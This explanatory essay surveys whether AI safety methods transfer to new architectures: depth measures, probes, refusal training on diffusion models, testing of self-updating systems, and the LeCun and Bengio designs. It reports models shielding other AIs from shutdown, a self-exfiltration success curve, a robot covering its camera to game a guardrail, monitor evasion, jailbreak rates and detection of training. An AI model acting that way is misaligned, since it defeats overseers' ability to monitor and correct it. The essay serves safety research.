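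Continued learning can make a system's reasoning harder to read, depending on when the weights change. Updates that a developer makes between tasks add no hidden steps. If the system updates its own weights while it works on an answer, those updates count as hidden steps, because they can carry unreadable results forward. A system that learned entirely by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, would have no readable points inside it, since it never learned to produce the kinds of material people make, such as text.

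For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, lists of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $60\times(48+17+17)=4{,}920$. Doubling the text length adds only 60. Running all the layers twice doubles the depth to 9,840, and a thousand steps of latent reasoning bring it to 4.9 million. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly for years. A switch to latent reasoning would therefore stand out, which is why Redwood wants companies to report their models' depth.

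The absolute numbers have limited meaning because they depend on how depth is defined. Redwood's formula gives about 2,000 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Redwood allows each operation to do more. Sheffield and colleagues recommend calculating depth the same way for a secret model and a public one, then expressing the secret model's depth as a multiple of the public model's. They also acknowledge that their definition gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a misleadingly high depth, because it counts long sequences of very small calculations that probably contribute little to reasoning.

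A more serious limit is that the measure ignores most of what happens in later training. If RL turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way so that developers could know the figure in advance, and they present it as a complement to direct tests of readability. A low depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as human language, but people may no longer be able to understand them.

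Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that depth limits of this size offer much assurance. He asked specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics behind the measure, and they told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is "*very low*". Arike takes him to mean that even hundreds of layers would be too many. The field's theorems mostly concern what shallow circuits can't do as problems grow without limit. They don't show that a circuit thousands of operations deep can't carry out a particular plan. A circuit that adds numbers in pairs can sum a billion of them in 30 steps, so a few thousand steps allow a great deal of computation.

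The harm from extra depth therefore has to be measured by experiment, and few experiments exist. A study Arike worked on found that 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could complete without written reasoning. If that held generally, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times longer, so a depth "within a factor of two" could still mean a large change. The study's comparisons of open models had several confounding factors, and Arike expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Joey Yudelson used the same kind of data to estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on one sabotage test. A modest increase in depth could thus let a model do much more work without written reasoning while only slightly improving its ability to evade monitors.

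## Would today's safety methods work on it?

To keep a model safe, developers monitor its written reasoning, examine the numbers inside the network, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test it before release. Researchers developed these methods mostly on transformers that write from left to right and stop learning before release. How well each method works on a new design depends on which of those features the design drops.

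### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of those numbers, that researchers train to detect something, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the network's internal state while it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the internal state as a mixture of a few features out of thousands, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Given an internal state $x$, it produces feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$, and training minimises:

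$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most features to zero.

These tools rely on researchers being able to read and change a model's internal numbers, and on a concept appearing in those numbers as a fairly consistent direction. They don't depend on the model using attention.

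Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested interpretability tools developed for transformers on the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. Steering worked, but often more weakly than in transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model, compared with 20 in a transformer of similar size. They also trained a Mamba model to answer incorrectly whenever a question contained the name Bob. Probes trained only on questions that mentioned Alice, which the model answered correctly, could still find the right answer in its internal state when it answered a Bob question incorrectly.

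*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders to compare a small transformer with a small Mamba model. It matched each transformer feature with the Mamba feature that responded most similarly across a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. Comparing the transformer with a second copy, trained from a different random start, gave 0.76, so the change of architecture made little difference. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word. Complex features matched less well, and safety researchers tend to care about complex ones, such as deception.

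A later comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found that Mamba grouped unrelated oddities of grammar and formatting into one feature, while the transformer kept them separate. The paper attributes this to Mamba's limited memory. A monitor that relied on such a feature would give false alarms.

The best recent evidence concerns refusal. In a transformer, a single direction in the internal numbers largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether other designs have the same direction. They ran a transformer and a Mamba model on the same prompts, collected the internal numbers as tables $X$ and $Y$, and looked for the rotation $R$ that best lines them up:

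$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\ \lVert XR-Y\rVert$$

A rotation can turn a set of points but can't stretch or bend it, so it can't make unrelated shapes match. After the rotation, a probe for harmful requests trained on the transformer worked almost perfectly on the Mamba model. But on the hardest category of prompts, which the researchers had kept out of training, the transformer's probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the Mamba model's own probe. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the figure fell to 33 percent, which is worse than guessing.

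Removing the borrowed direction also weakened the Mamba model's refusals, so the direction helps cause them. The result held for a hybrid model and, less strongly, for RWKV.

The tools still needed some adjustment. Each layer of these networks computes new numbers and adds them to a running total. Bosco and Srinivasan had to estimate the refusal direction from the new numbers, because a direction estimated from the running total produced broken text. The component that produces the new numbers differs between designs, and the settings for one model failed on another. But when Bosco and Srinivasan had few labelled examples for the new model, the borrowed direction caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than a probe trained from scratch on those examples, at the same false-alarm rate.

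All of these models learned from human text. Fitting the rotation requires running both systems on the same prompts, which is impossible if one of them can't process text.

### Diffusion and hidden reasoning

Text diffusion models need larger adjustments. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two of them, Dream and LLaDA. They had to choose whether to train on the words already visible in the text or on the blanks still to be filled, a choice that doesn't arise with an ordinary model. They also had to apply steering at every revision. With these changes, the features were understandable, and steering often worked better than in comparable transformers. In the deepest layer they tested, steering scored 0.38 on Dream and −0.02 on the transformer Qwen 2.5, on a scale that combines the strength of the effect with the fluency of the text. Qwen did slightly better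 in one of the middle layers. Repeated revision may help because it gives researchers many chances to intervene.

Models that reason in hidden numbers are a harder case. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers when the researchers cut out the hidden steps, so those steps contributed very little to the answers.

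The hidden steps did matter on school mathematics. One problem asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated the hidden states into their nearest words, they found 30, then 40, then 70. Depending on the model, they recovered a complete expected solution for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers.

This is encouraging, but both designs learned from written solutions, which probably made their hidden steps resemble written ones. The models were also small, with at most about a billion parameters. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for the reasoning without knowing the solution in advance, they could confirm a chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where a safety monitor would most need to follow the reasoning.

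Results on looped transformers are mixed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that each loop often repeats the stages of computation found in an ordinary model, which suggests that existing tools should work on looped models too. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found little readable reasoning in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and what was readable depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

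A tool can also produce a convincing but false explanation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore recommends changing the hidden states to see whether the answer changes as predicted, and warns that even this test's results can fit several explanations.

### A monitor that fails within one family

A tool can fail without any radical change of design. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), an independent researcher tested whether probes could detect when a transformer was about to predict the next word badly. Much of what such a probe picks up is simply the model's own confidence, which anyone can already see in its output. Carmichael therefore removed the part that confidence explains. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $\ell$ the model's error on a word, and $\hat s$ and $\hat\ell$ the values one would predict from the model's confidence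 and the overall size of its internal numbers. With all the quantities converted to ranks, the measure is:

$$\rho=\text{corr}\big(s-\hat s,\ \ell-\hat\ell\big)$$

This correction removed an average of 60 percent of the apparent signal across 14 models. The remaining signal varied a good deal within Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with nearly the same method.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Remaining signal |
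|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

Carmichael treats a signal below 0.15 as too weak to rely on. Both models with 24 layers and 16 heads fell below that threshold, as did a third model of the same shape trained on a deduplicated version of the text. More elaborate probes didn't find a reliable signal in them either. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a signal of 0.314 early in training, but the signal faded as the model's predictions kept improving. By the end of training, it predicted text better than the 1-billion-parameter model, whose signal had lasted.

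The title is a stronger claim than the data can support. The main comparison has only eight sizes, so picking two at random would produce a gap this large one time in 28. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so nobody can tell whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters. Training matters as well. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama 0.093.

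The results are still a good reason to check a monitor on every new model, including ordinary transformers. They don't contradict the refusal findings, because whether a request is harmful depends on the text, which every model receives. Training may not preserve a sign of the model's own mistakes.

### Teaching a model to refuse

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Preference training uses two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) describes a common version. Let $g(y)$ measure how much more likely the model has become to give an answer $y$ since this training began:

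$$g(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, training then minimises:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,(g(a)-g(b))}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the model's current probability of giving an answer, $p_{\text{before}}$ is its probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more than it did before.

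An ordinary language model can calculate the exact probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A text diffusion model fills in words in no fixed order, so it can only estimate that probability. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, explains that noise in these estimates makes preference training very unstable. Methods developed for LLaDA 1.5 reduced the noise enough to make this kind of training practical.

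Safety training seems to carry over well for plain harmful requests. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models before and after their developers trained them to act as assistants. The share of unsafe answers fell from 86 to 1 percent for LLaDA and from 66 to 2 percent for Dream.

Attempts to get around the training are more revealing. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gave three finished diffusion models several kinds of further training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

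| Further training | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 58.4 | 40.2 |
| Refusal training | 51.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 |
| Preference training | 21.6 | 48.6 | 22.7 |
| Training designed for diffusion | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Ordinary refusal training helped only a little, and it lowered LLaDA's mathematics score from 41.4 to 37.0. Jeung and colleagues think the problem is that it teaches a whole response that starts with a refusal. That suits a model that writes from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in the middle of an answer before the beginning. Their own method teaches the model to replace harmful words with an end marker wherever they occur, and it left LLaDA's mathematics score at 40.6. The comparison may favor their method, since they designed it and chose the alternatives, but it did better by a large margin on all three models.

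The order of writing also affects refusals. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that diffusion models mostly settle whether to refuse within the first 8 percent of their revision steps. Signs of a refusal appeared during the writing of 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model kept them in only 4 percent. The model had therefore learned something about refusing from its training, but lost it in the process of writing. Developers can recover some of what is lost without retraining. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) changed how diffusion models choose which words to keep and had them check each finished block, which reduced the success rate of six kinds of attack from 47.9 to 14.7 percent.

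Diffusion models seem safer in some respects. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack built for ordinary models succeeded 16 percent of the time against LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion model, compared with about 50 percent against a similar-sized transformer. Part of that advantage may exist only because attackers have had less practice with diffusion models.

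State-space models generate text from left to right, so developers can use the usual training unchanged. The ones Bosco and Srinivasan studied had learned to refuse, and they did so through much the same internal direction as transformers. A detector based on the researchers' method also kept working on a Mamba model when an attacker adapted to it, while the same attack weakened a transformer's detector. But different companies trained these models on different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether architecture makes refusal easier or harder to teach.

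All of this training builds on a model that already understands language and can produce a refusal. A robot controller or a game-playing system may be unable to refuse in words. If the system also learned mainly from rewards, the deeper problem would be the goals it had learned, and examples of polite refusals would do little to change them.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Before release, developers give a model a set of tasks and record what it can do. The results remain a fair guide to the model in use as long as its weights stay the same, although new tools or better prompts can still bring out abilities that the testers missed. If the system learns from each experience, its weights keep changing, so after a week of use nobody has tested the current version.

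Suppose that a developer wants to be sure a system can't copy itself to another computer. The system succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts during testing, so the developer releases it. In use it learns from practice, and each attempt removes 1 percent of its remaining chance of failure. After $n$ attempts, its chance of success is:

$$p_n=1-0.98\times0.99^{\,n}$$

| Attempts since release | Chance of success |
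|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 67 | 50% |
| 200 | 87% |

At ten attempts a day, the system would reach 50 percent within a week. If a thousand copies each made ten attempts a day and shared what they learned, they would reach it in about ten minutes. The test result was correct for the system as tested, but it soon stopped applying because the system changed.

The developer could have let the system practise during the test. Its success rate would have risen tenfold after only 20 attempts, a clear warning. Testing how fast a system learns is therefore better than testing what it can already do. It works less well if the learning takes months, or if the skill comes from practice at something the testers didn't think to include. Byrnes's imagined AI is the extreme case, because testers can't list every job it might learn. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares it to a person who learns to use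 an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without any engineer adapting the person's brain.

A system that was safe when tested could also lose its safety training as it keeps learning. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that this could happen by accident, or because a malicious user feeds the system bad data. The paper says today's language models mostly stay fixed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new things erases what a model learned before. Such forgetting could also erase a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

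Some evidence already comes from systems whose weights don't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a programming agent, built on a large Qwen model, that saved lessons about what had worked in past tasks and consulted them later. After it built up this memory, its rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The saved lessons seem to have influenced the agent more than its training did. Some evaluators have begun to account for this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares agents with and without accumulated memory.

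In robotics, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that every update to a robot's model could make a previously safe behaviour worse, and that repeating every test after every update is impractical. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, found no humanoid system with a mechanism to protect safety-critical skills from later updates. It suggests judging the safety of the whole learning process, including the limits on each update. Recent systems make this easier by storing what they learn in separate parts, such as an external memory, so developers can test those parts and undo changes to them. A system that spread new lessons throughout its weights would be harder to repair.

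Keeping a system fixed also has risks. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, accepts that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively, but argues that its behaviour gets worse as the world changes. A robot that can't adapt to a worn joint or a new safety rule is not obviously safer than one that can. This is a good argument for updating systems, but developers can do that in batches and test each new version before release. That would keep most of the value of the tests, but the system would learn more slowly.

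### Methods against designs

In the table, "tested" and "partly tested" refer to studies and systems described so far, most of which involve small models. In the last column, "tested" means researchers have measured both abilities and responses to harmful requests, and "partly tested" means they have measured less than that, or only under narrow conditions.

| Design | Interpretability tools | Safety training | Testing before release |
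|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | Tested; mostly work after adjustment | Partly tested; finished models refuse, but no matched comparison | Tested |
| Looped transformer | Partly tested; mixed results | Untested | Partly tested; abilities only, and the number of loops can change later |
| Latent feedback | Partly tested; small models | Untested | Partly tested; abilities only |
| Text diffusion | Tested; work after adjustment | Tested; ordinary refusal training is weak against attacks | Tested |
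| World model of abstract states | Untested | Untested | Partly tested; simple robot tasks |
| RL from scratch | Untested outside games | Untested | Partly tested; games only |
| Continual learning | Untested | Partly tested; refusals weakened in an agent with memory | Partly tested; results went out of date |
| Brain-like designs | Untested; no capable system exists | Untested | Untested |
| Non-digital hardware | Untested | Untested | Untested |

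## Could a different architecture be easier to control?

Most research on controlling new designs tests whether methods that worked on transformers still work. A few researchers instead want to choose the design for its safety. Yann LeCun would write an AI's limits into the part that makes plans. Yoshua Bengio would build a predictor with no goals. Other developers hope that sparser or more modular networks will be easier to inspect.

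### Limits written into a planner

Training makes a language model likely to refuse harmful requests, but no separate component contains a rule against them, and an unusual prompt can get around the training. LeCun's alternative, objective-driven AI, keeps goals and limits in a separate component. LeCun (2024) presented this design in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, as a route to systems that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

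Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. A short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ with the lowest total cost:

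$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ C(s_{1:T})+\sum_i w_i\,G_i(s_{1:T}),\qquad s_t=W(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

The world model $W$ predicts each state $s_t$ from the one before. $C$ measures how badly the predicted states serve the user's request. Each guardrail $G_i$ is 0 if the plan stays within some limit and 1 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the penalty for exceeding that limit. A user can change $C$ but not the guardrails, which the developer sets.

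In a hypothetical example, a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the counter while a child sits on the floor. The robot loses one point for each second it takes and 100 points for coming within a metre of the child.

| Plan | Seconds | Closest distance | Cost if the guardrail uses the real distance | Cost if it uses the distance the camera reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the child | 5 | 0.3 m | 105 | 105 |
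| Go round the table | 12 | 1.5 m | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for the child to leave | 30 | 4 m | 30 | 30 |
| Cover the camera, then go straight past | 7 | 0.3 m | 107 | 7 |

With the real distance, the robot goes round the table. It would do so even if the user told it to hurry, and nobody had to train it on examples of refusing. The main attraction of the design is that the limit also applies to plans the developer never thought of.

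If the programmer defined the guardrail in terms of camera images, covering the camera becomes the best-scoring plan. LeCun's design offers some protection because it applies the guardrail to predicted states of the world, not to raw images. A good world model would still include the child after the picture went dark, but the developer would have to identify which part of a learned state represents the child. Even a perfect distance rule has gaps, since shutting the child in the next room might take nine seconds in total, less than going round the table.

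The size of the penalty matters too. If a chair blocked the way round and the child stayed for two minutes, the robot would lose 120 points by waiting and only 105 by going straight past, so it would go straight past. A developer could forbid passing close to the child altogether, but a realistic world model predicts some risk for almost every plan, so a robot that accepted no risk would never pick up the knife.

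### What the cost module leaves unsolved

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that this design might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard problem in the Intrinsic Cost module, the fixed part of the cost. A programmer can patch the rules for an AI working in a kitchen, but an AI running a company would need a formula for harm that held up against plans no person had imagined. Byrnes agreed with a reader who remarked that this sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

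The system's long-range plans also depend on a learned module, not only on the fixed rules. The planner can predict only so far ahead, and beyond that it relies on a critic, a network that learns to estimate future costs. If the critic is wrong about some kind of plan, the system can choose that plan even though the fixed rules are sound.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes design changes that might meet Byrnes's objections. It recommends the exercise even to people who don't expect anyone to build the system, because researchers will need practice at finding flaws in AI-written safety proposals. LeCun himself expects alignment to be manageable, and regards claims about it as speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI.

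Vendrov, in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, compares making LeCun's architecture safe to making self-driving cars safe. Engineers can understand and debug each component of a car, but getting the components to work together safely on real roads takes enormous amounts of testing and redundancy. The comparison suits a kitchen robot, whose mistakes are visible and whose programmers can correct them. It fits less well if the planner can foresee a correction and avoid it, which is the case that worries Byrnes. The robot tests of V-JEPA 2 measured whether the planner reached its goals, so they don't show how well guardrails hold when breaking them would help the planner reach a goal.

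### A predictor with no goals

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as AI that tries to understand and explain the world but does not pursue goals in it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that both imitation and RL give models hidden goals, whereas Byrnes finds imitation of human text fairly reassuring. As evidence on imitation, Bengio cited models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He thinks this behavior is hard to explain by reward but is what a person might do for others like them.

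Scientist AI therefore changes the training data and the objective. Software first labels almost every text as a record of what somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.

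A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write its target as:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid x,D)$$

$Q$ is the Predictor's probability for statement $y$ in context $x$. $P$ is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the fixed dataset $D$. To explain why the company called its product safe, the Predictor has to consider whether the claim is true. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50 percent probability that the product is safe. If the company would make the claim 99 percent of the time when the product is safe and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, the claim raises that probability only to 52 percent. A pass from a laboratory that passes 95 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones would raise it from 50 to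 90 percent. A model trained to imitate the texts would learn mainly that people call the product safe.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes human-readable statements that might explain the evidence. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and can average over several explanations.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. Developers can't reward an answer for its effects, or even choose between saved versions by how well they performed after release. The Predictor can forecast that an answer would cause a panic, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing one.

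Outside the Predictor, a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. For a harmful event $H$ that the designers have defined, it calculates:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.5 percent ($\Delta=1.61$) and allow one that raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent ($\Delta=0.69$). But ten answers that each doubled the odds could together raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to about 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say developers must separately check or assume that the whole series is safe.

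### How strong the safety case is

The main theorem concerns Predictors that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. At any step of training:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define $R_{\text{shell}}$ by grouping randomly initialised Predictors according to training loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

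They expect both quantities to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

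They call that figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the real share could be far larger, because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one slow style of manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes at once. The paper's more detailed argument also allows for this kind of failure, because under it dangerous Predictors are rare if harmful errors noticeably raise the training loss, but may not be if those errors barely affect it.

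The proof takes a few lines once we assume that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is limited. In practice, nobody can directly calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. Researchers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The theorem is therefore best read as a precise list of what would have to be true for its conclusion to follow.

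The list also has practical gaps. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. They acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's sentences. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, or agents built around the Predictor.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the evidence for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical.

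LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers gave a text to Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed the models' internal numbers at one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence. Developers use similar disturbances in training, so a model might learn to detect when it is being trained. The experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

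### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor without goals can still help someone who has them. A user could list possible actions, ask how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one. Bengio now wants to build agents this way deliberately, with a condition on harm:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ Q(\text{goal}\mid a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\text{harm}\mid a)<\varepsilon$$

The result resembles LeCun's planner, with an estimate of harm in place of a handwritten guardrail. In the kitchen example, a good Predictor would estimate a high probability that covering the camera would lead to the child being injured, whatever the camera showed. Designers could also describe harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor could allow for several interpretations. But the designers would still have to choose the description, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a description able to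 withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

Anyone who controlled the software could also delete the condition on harm. The safety case doesn't address this, since it excludes misuse. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* describes a less deliberate route, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail might block such an answer, but only if it classified the agent as dangerous.

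A guardrail is also more likely to fail when an agent searches over many actions. If the guardrail missed one harmful plan in a thousand and an agent tried 5,000 harmful plans, the probability that at least one would get through is 99 percent, assuming independent errors. Bengio raises the same concern about pairing a clever agent with a weaker guardrail. Part of his answer is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That should help, but the reliability estimates could be wrong for the same plans that the guardrail misses.

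*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that can't act will be a poor scientist. Data might show that people who take a vitamin are healthier, without showing whether the vitamin helps or healthy people are more likely to buy it. A trial could settle the question. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, audited software run searches and gather information, and the Predictor could learn from records of past experiments. The system could therefore learn about causes, though waiting for outside approval might make it slower than an agent that experiments freely.

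### Designs meant to be easier to inspect

Pathway makes a different kind of safety claim for BDH, the family of brain-inspired networks that includes its puzzle solver. In 2025 the company reported that only about 5 percent of a BDH model's neurons were active at a time. Its researchers also found individual connections that strengthened when a text mentioned a currency or a country. Finding such concepts in a transformer usually requires a second network, so BDH could save researchers some work.

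But currencies and countries are easy concepts, and a safety monitor would need to find harder ones. A better test would give one team a BDH model and another team a transformer of equal ability, allow both the same amount of time, and compare how often each team found a hidden fault. Outsiders can't run that test properly for now because Pathway is secretive about BDH-CQ.

Dividing a system into modules doesn't guarantee that people can read what the modules send each other, either. LeCun's design assumes that training can pass error signals from one module back to another, so the numbers that modules exchange would not count as readable by Redwood's measure. The Explainer's sentences are more promising because they are in ordinary language, but developers would still have to check that training had not changed what the words meant.

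*AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with other safeguards. Two filters that each missed 5 percent of dangerous actions would together miss 0.25 percent if their mistakes were independent, but 5 percent if they missed the same ones. Filters trained on similar data could easily share mistakes, so developers need to measure how often the filters miss the same actions.

### Safety as a selling point

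Byrnes complains that researchers use words such as "controllability" and "interpretability" to promote work that mainly makes AI more capable. LeCun's proposal fits the complaint fairly well. Its public presentation emphasises steerable and safe AI, but more than half of the body of his 2022 paper is about designing and training the world model. A better world model would help a robot reach its goals whether or not anyone had worked out what those goals should be.

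People also use "controllable" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. An engineer may call a robot controllable if it reliably does what its operator asks. Someone worried about superintelligence wants to know whether people could still stop or correct a system that had the wrong goal. Researchers can make useful progress on reliability, and describe it honestly, without making a system easier to stop or correct.

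The complaint is less fair to LawZero, which has published its assumptions and suggested ways to disprove them. But LawZero claims more in its publicity than in its paper. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but the paper recommends withholding answers when uncertainty is high, which would make the system less useful even if every answer it gave were accurate.

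Researchers can reasonably reply that nobody can test a safer design without building it. The test that Bengio and colleagues propose, for example, would involve training many models and searching for dangerous ones. The need to build a design in order to test it justifies prototypes, but not necessarily a race to make them as capable as possible. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an experiment could retrain an existing language model with their objective, which would provide some evidence without requiring a new frontier model. A developer's safety claim is more credible if the developer has run a test that the design could have failed.

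### Whether anyone would use it

Safer designs compete for money with systems that already sell. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany that September. The commitment is large for a nonprofit but far less than AMI Labs raised in its first round. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter because the frontier moves so fast and costs so much to match.

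Bengio expects to reuse the networks, training techniques and most of the training text used for today's models, and doesn't think the work will take a decade. That should make his approach cheaper than many alternatives. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of building them. But the full version of Scientist AI can't start from a trained language model, so LawZero would have to pay for its own initial training. Averaging over several explanations would also require more computation for each answer.

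Companies have been willing to accept some loss of oversight in a more capable product. OpenAI released Astra to customers after finding that monitors could follow its reasoning less well than before. A safer but clearly weaker design would probably need customers who value reliability enough to pay for it, such as hospitals or banks.

LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail avoids part of this problem, because a company could add the Predictor to an agent it already uses. The guardrail would still have to be accurate enough not to interrupt the agent too often. If an agent took 200 harmless actions to finish a task and the guardrail blocked 0.5 percent of them on average, only 37 percent of tasks would finish without an interruption. A company could reduce interruptions by raising the threshold for blocking an action, but the guardrail would then let more harmful actions through.

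## Would laws and compute limits reach it?

Laws in the European Union and California require companies that build the largest AI models to do some safety work, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws identify the models that need the most attention mainly by training compute, so a system that became dangerous after a small training run might escape their strictest rules.

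### Why regulators count operations

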